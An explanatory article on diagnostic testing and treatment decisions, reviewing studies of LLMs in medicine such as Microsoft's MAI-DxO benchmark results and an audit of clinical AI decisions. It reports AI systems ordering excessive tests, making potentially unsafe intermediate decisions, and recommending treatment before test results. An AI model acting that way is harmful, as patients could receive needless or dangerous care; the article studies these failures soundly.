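Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the diagnoses. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The table adds assumed rates for a chest X-ray, which counts as positive if it shows a patch in the lung. The D-dimer rates are consistent with the earlier specificity of 45%.

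| Diagnosis | Pretest probability | D-dimer positive | X-ray positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Anything else | 50% | 35% | 5% |

Before any test, the entropy is 1.36 bits. The D-dimer is positive 59% of the time, which raises the entropy slightly to 1.42 bits because the probabilities become more even. It is negative 41% of the time, which lowers the entropy to 0.80 bits. The average entropy after the test is 0.59 × 1.42 + 0.41 × 0.80 ≈ 1.17 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.19 bits. The same calculation for the X-ray gives an average of 0.90 bits and a gain of about 0.46 bits, more than twice as much.

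This measure ranks the X-ray first, even though its result would not change whether she needs a CT scan. A positive X-ray leaves the probability of embolism at about 2.8% and a negative one leaves it at about 14%, and the CT scan is worth doing at both. A negative D-dimer can show that she doesn't need the scan. The X-ray would still help the physician decide about antibiotics, and the patient might well have both tests on the same visit.

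Information gain counts all uncertainty equally, whether or not it matters to the patient. That is why a dangerous but unlikely candidate may need testing for first. A rough way to set priorities is to multiply the probability of each diagnosis by the benefit of treating it. Embolism scores 10% × 18 = 1.8. If treating pneumonia has a benefit of 3, pneumonia scores only 40% × 3 = 1.2, although it is four times as likely. Urgency matters too, because some conditions can't wait a day for a test.

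Entropy also depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* used entropy to measure LLMs' uncertainty about where in the brain a patient's seizures began. Changes in the prompt raised the models' confidence by as much as 35%, but high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. If a physician calculates entropy from an AI's own probabilities, a low value shows only that the AI assigned most of the probability to one answer.

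Models may also settle on a diagnosis before the evidence has ruled out the alternatives. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,050 cases, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses. In 99% of cases, the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, answered before the findings had ruled out the nine wrong ones. Larger and newer models did so less often, but some kept waiting after they had enough evidence. The seven models with a reasoning mode all answered too early in at least 94% of cases when it was switched on.

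Feng and colleagues then held back the early answers until the marked point, and accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Presenting the same early findings in a different order also changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Other LLMs set the marked points, and the models tested were all open-weight, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current systems. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, an AI system that requests tests step by step, has instructions to look for tests that distinguish between its leading hypotheses.

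### Limits of the test's published rates

The calculation for the D-dimer and the scan uses the post-test probability from one test as the pretest probability for the other. This works only if the scan performs equally well in patients with a positive and a negative D-dimer. Sox and colleagues warn that researchers seldom check this assumption, known as conditional independence.

It could easily fail here, because small clots may be both less likely to raise the D-dimer and harder to see on a scan. In the 40% example, a negative D-dimer left a probability of 6.9%. If the scan still finds 90% of the remaining clots, a normal scan lowers it to about 0.8%. If the scan finds only half of them, the probability is still about 3.8%, and the physician might stop looking too soon.

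Published rates also come from patients who may differ from the physician's own. Early studies of a test often compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers, which makes both sensitivity and specificity look better than they will be in a clinic. Rates are also distorted when physicians mostly send patients with a positive first test for the definitive test. Patients with negative results are then underrepresented in the study, and both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate come out too high.

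Estimates of a test's accuracy can differ greatly between studies. Sox and colleagues list 13 studies of CT for detecting the spread of lung cancer to the center of the chest. Sensitivity ranged from 29% to 95%, and the false-positive rate from 2% to 54%. In one study, the scan was positive more often in patients without spread than in patients with it.

*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) examines what happens when a physician accounts for this uncertainty by calculating a range of post-test probabilities instead of a single one. For some tests, the range includes the pretest probability whatever the result, an effect known as dilation. In the example of the 13 CT studies, from a pretest probability of 50%, a positive scan could mean anything from about 35% to 97%, and a negative one anything from about 7% to 61%, so the scan would replace a definite figure with a wide range. A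 single outlying study causes the dilation here, and a physician with a good reason to discard it could conclude that a positive scan raises the probability.

### Where the pretest probability comes from

Physicians are often poor at estimating these probabilities. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 practitioners in the United States, most of them physicians, about common primary care scenarios. For a woman with a fever, a productive cough and shortness of breath, the median estimate for pneumonia was 80%, whereas published evidence supported 25% to 42%. After a positive chest X-ray, the median estimate rose to 95%, compared with 46% to 65% in the evidence. After a negative one, it fell to 50%, compared with 10% to 19%. Nearly three-quarters said they would prescribe antibiotics even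 after the negative X-ray.

Most of the error in this scenario came from the starting estimate. Someone who began at 80% and applied the published likelihood ratios correctly would reach about 91% after a positive X-ray and 57% after a negative one, not far from the practitioners' answers. For a cardiac stress test, the practitioners also overestimated the strength of a positive result. Their estimates implied a likelihood ratio of about 21, while the evidence supported 2 to 2.7. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found overestimates in all six scenarios given to 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

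Early comparisons suggested that LLMs might help estimate the probability of disease. AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT outperforms clinicians in post-negative test disease probability* reports a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did better than clinicians before a test and after a negative result, but not as well after a positive one. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the scenarios from Morgan and colleagues. The model performed much like GPT-4, except on the cardiac stress test, where its estimates were closer to the evidence than GPT-4's or the clinicians'. Both comparisons used only a few textbook-like scenarios, which may be easier for a model than real records.

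Results from real records are less encouraging. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested two older open models on sepsis, irregular heartbeat and heart failure in 660 hospital patients. They either asked the model for a percentage or read off the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word. On average, neither method separated patients with the disease from patients without it better than chance. The next-word probabilities all lay between 32% and 34%. A conventional statistical model trained on the hospital's own data did better. A next-word probability measures how likely a text is to continue in a certain way, which may have little to do with how many such patients are ill.

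Probability estimates can also rank patients well but be too high or too low. When an estimator is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% probability turn out to have the disease. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 0.30.

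Calibration varies between recent models on the same cases. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, the calibration error was 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3 and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7, though their scores on a broader measure of probabilistic accuracy did not differ significantly. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a ChatGPT model predicted a complication of brain bleeds about as well as two intensive care specialists, but its confidence score was not a reliable sign of accuracy. AMIE's internal confidence was also an unreliable sign of accuracy in the Boston clinic.

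Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show why the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one probability can stand for two different situations. A 40% probability of embolism may mean that the symptoms really fit several diseases, and then the physician should order further tests. It may also mean that the patient is unlike the cases the model learned from, in which case the physician should set the estimate aside.

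An earlier estimate in the prompt can also influence the answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, estimate the risk that intensive care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the current clinical data the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's estimate by 26 percentage points on average. Some change is reasonable, since Bayes' rule also gives different answers from different starting estimates. But the researchers had invented these starting estimates, and misleading ones made the predictions considerably worse.

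The model also raised its estimate by 45 points after strong signs of worsening but lowered it by only 26 after equally strong signs of improvement. Part of this gap arose because many estimates were already low and had little room to fall, but a gap remained after Zeng and Zhang corrected for that. If other models behave the same way, an AI may not lower its estimate enough after a negative D-dimer.

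Physicians can estimate the pretest probability of pulmonary embolism more dependably, using validated scoring rules. The revised Geneva score adds points for eight findings. A total of 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 10 means intermediate risk, and 11 or more means high risk. A 58-year-old woman with a heart rate of 88 and none of the other findings has 3 points. If the examination shows that one leg is swollen and tender along its deep veins, she gets 4 more points and moves from low to intermediate risk.

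Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 would reach the same risk categories as the score. When they listed the findings without naming the score and asked how many points each should carry, the model gave the published values in all 20 attempts. They then described all 384 possible combinations of findings and asked for a risk category. When the description stated whether each finding was present or absent, as a careful medical note does, the model agreed with the score in 42% of cases and rated 24% of the high-risk combinations as low risk. Agreement rose to 63% when the description listed only the findings that were present.

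The model also changed its answer for about a quarter of the combinations when the researchers ran the same prompts again. The study shows that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. It doesn't show that the model would miss more clots than the score, because the patients were artificial and the score itself can be wrong about who has a clot. Adding up the points by hand takes less than a minute and gives the same total every time. If the AI's estimate is much higher than the score's, the physician can ask which finding accounts for the difference and check it with the patient.

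## Tests proposed by AI, their accuracy and their cost

A scoring rule gives the physician a starting probability for one diagnosis, but the physician still has to choose the next test and can ask an LLM to suggest one. Most of the studies described so far can't show whether such suggestions are good, because they gave the model a finished case, including the results of tests that a physician had already chosen. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft preprint first released in June, introduced the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), in which the AI sees a result only after asking for it. A later version of the study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026.

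### How the benchmark works

SDBench uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 to teach doctors about difficult diagnoses. The solver, which can be an AI or a physician, has to uncover each case in steps, whereas Google's earlier model received similar cases in full.

1. The solver reads an abstract of two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, shadows on his chest images and a high share of red cells in his blood.
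2. At each turn, the solver asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. An order must name the test, so "blood work" is too vague.
3. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It gives the solver only the findings requested and refuses to interpret them or offer hints.
4. The solver can commit to a diagnosis only once. A third model, the judge, then compares it with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.
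5. The researchers add up the cost. Each visit costs $300, and a run of questions counts as one visit until the solver orders a test. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large US health system.

If the 58-year-old woman with chest pain were a case in SDBench, the abstract might mention only her pain and shortness of breath. A solver would have to ask about her legs to find out that one was swollen.

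Solvers often request tests that the real doctors never ordered. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this revealed that the solver was on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

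The invented results could still make the cases easier. The gatekeeper has the diagnosis and returns what the test would probably have shown, which for a patient with a clot is a positive scan. Real scans miss some clots, so a solver may see fewer misleading results in SDBench than a physician does in a hospital.

The judge seems reasonably reliable. Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses independently and disagreed with it on five. In four of those, they thought the judge had been too strict.

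### How MAI-DxO picks the next test

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a set of instructions and programs around an existing LLM. The LLM plays a panel of five doctors, each with a different job:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and revises it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
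- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favorite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. It commits only when its certainty passes a set level. In one version, another call to the model estimates the price of each order, and the panel can then cancel tests.

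*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Without the panel, OpenAI's GPT-5 ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation that combined several factors. With the panel, the model linked the bleeding gums and missing teeth to the patient's earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

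Sometimes the best next step is to ask the patient a question. The preprint describes a hospital patient who drank hand sanitizer while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. A test for toxic alcohols then supported the right diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

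Both examples depend on thinking of the right disease before ordering any tests. Dr. Hypothesis is told to update probabilities by Bayes' rule, but the numbers come from the LLM, and LLMs often estimate such probabilities poorly. The panel may therefore gain more from comparing rival diagnoses and looking for contrary evidence than from updating probabilities.

### The results in *Science*

DoNews reports that MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis in 83.2% of the journal cases, compared with about 22% for physicians without reference materials and about 36% for physicians with them. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the 36% group as general physicians using textbooks and the internet.

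The new version also includes 325 emergency department patients from hospital records. MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of these cases and physicians in about 47%.

The table compares accuracy and estimated cost on the journal cases in both versions of the study.

| Version | Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
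| 2025 preprint | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 preprint | MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| 2025 preprint | MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 preprint | Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 *Science* | Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 *Science* | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 *Science* | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
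| 2026 *Science* | MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

MAI-DxO can cost less or more than physicians, depending on the version. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), Microsoft puts the system's cost at a third to a half of the physicians'. The version with a budget cost slightly less than half as much as physicians with references, but the version that scored 83.2% cost about 15% more than those physicians.

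Average costs also make a solver look better than it is if it stops early with the wrong answer. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $13,100 per correct diagnosis for the physicians, $6,500 for MAI-DxO with GPT-5 and $2,800 for the budgeted version. This comparison is rough because a wrong diagnosis in a real clinic usually leads to more visits and tests.

#### What changed since the preprint

In the preprint's best-known result, the AI diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for physicians. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, with a median of 12 years' experience. These physicians worked on the 56 most recent cases and gave 764 diagnoses, spending about 12 minutes and ordering about seven tests per case. The most accurate physician was right in 41% of cases.

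The researchers had told these physicians not to use search engines, LLMs or any other outside source, because they worried that participants would find the published cases online. The *Science* version includes physicians who could look things up. They were more accurate, which reduces the AI's advantage from about fourfold to a little over twofold. This comparison is much closer to ordinary practice, although some of these physicians could have come across a published case.

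The AI's earlier score of 85.5% came from running several panels on each case and having another panel choose among their answers. A single panel without a budget scored 81.9% in the preprint, which is probably the better comparison for the new 83.2%, so the AI's accuracy did not necessarily fall.

Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. IT之家 says the study's data show this, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best among the models tested. The panel added only 4.3 percentage points to GPT-5's accuracy but cut the cost by about a third. In the preprint, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models and helped the weaker ones most. Its three-point gain with o3 could be due to chance. *DxO* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, reports limited gains on emergency cases. With a strong model, the panel's main benefit seems to be fewer or cheaper tests.

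### Objections to the comparison

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) raises the common objections that the cases were simulated and that the doctors were not specialists working together.

Nori and colleagues accept that a generalist who saw one of the journal's patients would normally refer them to a specialist or ask colleagues for help. They chose generalists because the cases cover many areas of medicine, and they argue that no single doctor could be expected to master them all. They also ask whether an AI with broad knowledge should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team, but they didn't test a team. So the results show that MAI-DxO does better on these cases than a generalist working alone. The researchers suggest this may matter most in remote places where a generalist has nobody to consult.

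Microsoft defends the simulation as closer to practice than the multiple-choice exams that AI systems now pass easily. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters. His criticism of older tests is fair, but SDBench is still easier than interviewing a patient in some ways. The gatekeeper answers accurately and in medical language, whereas the woman with chest pain might not have noticed that her leg was swollen.

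The models may also have seen the cases in training. To check, the preprint kept the 56 newest cases hidden until the system's design was finished, and the AI did about as well on them as on the others. Most of the newest cases came out after the models' training data ended. The check is weaker for newer models, whose training data may include more of the cases.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there. Every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If a healthy person has seven tests, each wrongly positive 5% of the time and independent of the others, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A false positive can lead to a biopsy or a drug that the patient didn't need.

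The emergency cases in the new version partly answer this objection because they cover more common problems. But *SDBench*, the benchmark's website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the hospital cases as closer in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they usually have a diagnosis. The emergency results are therefore still weak evidence about patients who need only reassurance.

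The study also could not measure whether patients got better, because nobody treated a patient on the AI's advice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about the *Science* version, and the preprint says that its results don't establish that MAI-DxO works in practice. The cost estimates leave out pain, delay and the risks of a procedure, except where the price reflects them.

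Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to it directly, and researchers will compare its triage decisions with those of clinicians. Triage is a different task, however, from choosing tests for a puzzling illness.

### Whether LLMs order too many tests

Without the panel, GPT-5's costs were 78% higher than those of physicians with references. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which LLMs tended to favor more exhaustive workups, more tests and more referrals than the treating physicians, which substantially raised projected costs. Clinicians' plans also scored better than AMIE's on cost-effectiveness in the Boston clinic.

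In the preprint, the older GPT-4o's workups cost $2,745 per case, less than the physicians', but it was right only 49% of the time. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models considered fewer possibilities and so never ordered the tests that would have settled the diagnosis. The stronger reasoning models considered more possibilities and spent more on tests to check them.

The models' instructions may explain some of the extra testing. The basic prompt in the preprint told them to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but didn't mention cost. When MAI-DxO was given a budget, its costs fell by about half in the preprint and by nearly 60% in the *Science* version, while its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points each time. A physician using an ordinary chatbot may get a more sensible list of tests by asking it to consider cost and risk, though SDBench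 did not test physicians working with an AI.

Some of the extra tests are ones that physicians should have ordered. Bergamaschi and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, gave nine primary care physicians 200 written scenarios. The physicians' plans followed published recommendations in 50.5% of scenarios without AI recommendations and 70.0% with them, mainly because the physicians left out fewer necessary steps. Physicians who reject every test that looks excessive could make those omissions again. It is safer to review the proposed tests one at a time and consider whether asking the patient a question or ordering a cheaper test would distinguish the same diagnoses.

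### A correct diagnosis reached by an unsafe route

SDBench scores the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it. An AI could get full marks even if it suggested sending a patient with a clot home on the first day, as long as it eventually diagnosed the clot. In a November 2026 audit, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues looked for dangerous decisions made before the final diagnosis.

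The researchers used 300 cases: 96 heart admissions to a teaching hospital in China, 96 heart admissions from the US database MIMIC-IV, and 108 vignettes from the public benchmark ASCENT. They replayed each case in stages. For the hospital patients, each later day with new results was a checkpoint at which the AI had to decide on tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. It could see the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, but not the doctors' opinions. Unlike in SDBench, the AI never received a result for a test that nobody had performed.

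An LLM judge scored every decision for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The scores can differ because an unjustified blood test, for example, may be nearly harmless. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if any part of it, or anything it left out, scored 2 or more for harm.

The LLM judge had the patient's final diagnosis, which could make early decisions look worse in hindsight. Chen and colleagues instructed it to consider only the evidence available at the time and not to penalize the AI for missing a diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds also scored each decision in a sample of cases, and senior physicians settled the larger disagreements. Chen and colleagues used these scores to correct the judge's rates. The correction mattered because the judge's assessments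 differed most from the clinicians' on potential harm.

The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis.

| Cases | Runs with at least one potentially unsafe decision on the way |
|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% |

In the Chinese hospital cases, 24.8% of these runs also included a clinically unacceptable decision. In most failures, the AI left out an urgent action or settled on a diagnosis too early, and failures became more common later in the stay. The systems with the most accurate final diagnoses did not always make the safest decisions.

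These percentages are per patient, not per decision. A modest risk at each step can affect most patients by the end of a stay. The hospital cases averaged nearly five checkpoints. If each of four earlier decisions had an independent 18% chance of being unsafe, about 55% of runs would contain at least one unsafe decision.

The rates also combine systems of very different strength. The systems tested on the Chinese hospital cases included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but data rules or the study design limited the other two sets to systems built on smaller models that the researchers ran themselves. The higher rate on MIMIC-IV may partly reflect the weaker systems used there. The harm was only potential, since no patient received the AI's care.

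#### What happened after a correction

Chen and colleagues then tested whether feedback could help the AI recover from an error. They took 150 first errors that physicians had rated and continued each case from the same point. In one version, the AI was told only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, it was told what the problem was, what the right action was and why.

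| Result | Rejection alone | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The AI returned to clinically defensible decisions | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| The AI added something new and potentially unsafe within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Explained corrections were far more effective, but new problems also followed them more often. This may be partly because an AI that changes more of its plan has more chances to introduce a mistake. A physician who tells the AI to start blood thinners for the woman's suspected clot should reread the whole revised plan, because the AI may have added the drug but dropped the scan.

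## Deciding on treatment and answering for the decision

Once a diagnosis is probable enough to act on, the physician has to choose a management plan, and more than one may be reasonable. In an article for The Conversation, Andrew Parsons, a University of Virginia physician who studies how doctors make these choices, describes diagnosis as sorting a patient into a category and management as setting priorities. A diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong, but choosing a plan means trading one risk against another, even when the plan is to wait and see what happens.

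*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-centimeter lump that doctors find by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. The lump has a high chance of being cancer, but the best next step depends on the patient and the health system.

| Circumstances | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|
| The patient is unlikely to come back for follow-up | Take a tissue sample before the patient goes home |
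| The health system can reliably arrange follow-up | Schedule the tissue sample for a later visit |
| The patient is reluctant to have an invasive procedure | Do a PET scan, which can show whether the lump is active |
| The patient has a limited life expectancy | Repeat the scans from time to time |

Official guidance also differs by country. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, has a US and an international edition. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The US edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The international edition, which follows British guidance here, doesn't routinely recommend one when the risk is below 10%. On average, the seven Gemini models in the study scored 11 percentage points lower on international versions of such cases than on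 US versions, even though the prompt stated the country. A physician outside the United States should therefore check which country's threshold an AI has used.

### Two patients with the same probability

The treatment threshold can differ between patients with the same disease. The numbers in this example are again stipulated.

Suppose a positive D-dimer has raised the 58-year-old woman's probability of a pulmonary embolism to 16%, and the only CT scanner is out of order until morning. A second woman has the same symptoms, test result and probability, but she had a bleeding stomach ulcer last month. The physician has to decide whether to start each woman on blood thinners tonight. The benefit of treating a clot (B) is 18 for both women. The harm of treating someone without a clot (H) is 2 for the first woman and 8 for the second, who is more likely to bleed.

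| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold, H/(H + B) | 2/20 = 10% | 8/26 ≈ 31% |
| Average value of treating at 16% | 0.16 × 18 − 0.84 × 2 = +1.2 | 0.16 × 18 − 0.84 × 8 ≈ −3.8 |

The physician should treat the first woman and hold off on treating the second, perhaps sending her to a hospital with a working scanner. A bleed would harm the second woman even if she did have a clot, which lowers her B and raises her threshold further.

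The patient's tolerance of risk changes the threshold in the same way. If the first woman dreads a serious bleed so much that H should be 4, her threshold rises to about 18% and she should wait as well. The physician can stop the drug if the scan is normal in the morning, but nobody can reverse a bleed into the brain, which favors starting with a drug that wears off within hours.

An AI could do this arithmetic if it had information about the ulcer, the broken scanner and the woman's fear of bleeding, none of which follows from the diagnosis.

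### An early trial with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran one of the first randomized trials of LLM help with such decisions, from November 2023 to April 2024. They split 92 physicians in internal, emergency and family medicine, about a quarter still in training, into two groups of 46. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and one group could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to five vignettes, which were based on real patients and revealed new information in steps. Experts had agreed in advance which answers deserved points.

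| | Average score out of 100 | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 35.7 | 11.5 minutes |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 43.0 | 13.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7 | not reported |

After allowing for differences between physicians and between cases, the researchers estimated that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. A score of 43 means that a physician earned 43% of the available points, not that 43% of the decisions were right. A physician could earn more points by mentioning more of the steps on the experts' list.

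Part of the gain came from longer answers. The gain fell to 3.7 points when Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, and was 5.4 points when they adjusted for time instead. GPT-4 may also have helped by making physicians stop and think again. The trial couldn't test this because it had no group that reconsidered without an AI.

The scoring rewarded good answers but did not penalize bad ones, so the researchers rated potential harm separately. Severe harm was possible in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it, so the higher scores did not come with noticeably safer or more dangerous plans. GPT-4 alone did about as well as physicians using it, but with only five cases, the confidence interval includes differences of several points in either direction.

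GPT-4 is now several generations old. The trial remains useful as a randomized comparison, but its scores are weak evidence of what a current model would add.

### Advice measured against BMJ Best Practice

Google's November 2026 study used a newer model and many more cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 scenarios that an LLM had generated from BMJ Best Practice, with one physician per scenario. The physicians could look things up, but not with AI. After submitting each plan, they saw advice from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and merged four drafts into one, and could then revise the plan.

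Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded both versions of each plan on four levels. The top level meant the plan matched the guidance or was a suitable alternative, and the lowest meant it had a dangerous error, such as a contraindicated drug or a missed emergency. The 50.5% and 70.0% given earlier for this study are the shares of plans at the top level before and after the advice.

| Care setting | Scenarios | Top level before advice | Top level after advice | Plans that rose a level or more | Plans that fell a level or more |
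|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% | 16 | 5 |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% | 13 | 0 |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% | 22 | 1 |

The advice helped most in the cases least like the physicians' usual work. Five of the six plans that got worse were for clinic patients, the kind these physicians know best. Six plans are too few to establish a pattern, but revising a plan that is already good probably carries more risk. Across all 200 scenarios, physicians added an unsuitable test or treatment in 4.0%, dropped a necessary test in 3.5% and dropped a necessary treatment, referral or follow-up in 0.5%.

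In one scenario, the physician and the AI each started with a flawed plan. A 45-year-old woman was tired, forgetful and sensitive to cold, and her thyroid gland was enlarged. The physician suspected an underactive thyroid but didn't explicitly order free T4, one of the two hormone tests needed to confirm it. The AI ordered both tests but also recommended starting full-dose thyroid hormone before the results were back. The physician added the free T4 test and a memory assessment, and refused to prescribe the hormone until the results were in. The revised plan reached the top level.

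#### How far to trust the grading

Gemini models generated the scenarios, gave the advice and graded the plans, so the scores could have been inflated if Gemini models rate their own style more highly. The researchers adjusted the grader to physicians' ratings of 200 AI plans, and its ratings then matched theirs exactly in 89% of cases. But the physicians had seen an earlier version of the grader's rating before giving their own, and the agreement was measured on the same 200 plans used for the adjustment. All of these plans came from the AI, and the physicians rated only one as dangerous. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the grader would detect a dangerous plan from a physician.

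Grading against a detailed reference also favors complete answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that an LLM can easily list every test in the textbook, whereas a physician writes short notes and spreads tests over several visits. As in the GPT-4 trial, no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from simply reviewing the plans again.

The models also did worse on treatment than on diagnosis. The strongest scored about 90% on differential diagnosis but lower on tests and treatment. Even with the full relevant guideline in the prompt, 7.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans fell short of the top level. One patient had back pain and foot weakness, a sign of nerve damage that calls for an immediate MRI. The model usually postponed the scan because it applied the guideline's rule for uncomplicated back pain. When an AI cites a guideline, the physician should check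 that the cited part applies to the patient.

### The September 2026 comparison

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems with eight physicians on treatment as well as diagnosis. One of the systems, Doctorina, is made by the Cypriot company A.I. Doctor Medical Assist. Six of the study's nine authors have ties to Doctorina, including one co-founder. Doctorina runs on several OpenAI models, with separate instructions for questioning the patient and writing the recommendations. The other four systems were general models given a one-sentence instruction to pretend to be a doctor.

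The 150 cases were invented primary care consultations in Polish. Each physician or AI questioned a simulated patient by text, then proposed a diagnosis, tests and an initial treatment. The physicians, three of them still in training, each handled 30 cases in Warsaw in one session of about six hours, without reference works.

Other physicians compared the plans with a reference answer that three clinicians had approved. They rated tests and treatment separately from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor), and the researchers converted the average to a score out of 100:

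score = 100 × (5 − average rating) / 4

| | Tests | Initial treatment | Treatments rated poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 5.3% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.1 | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 26.3% |

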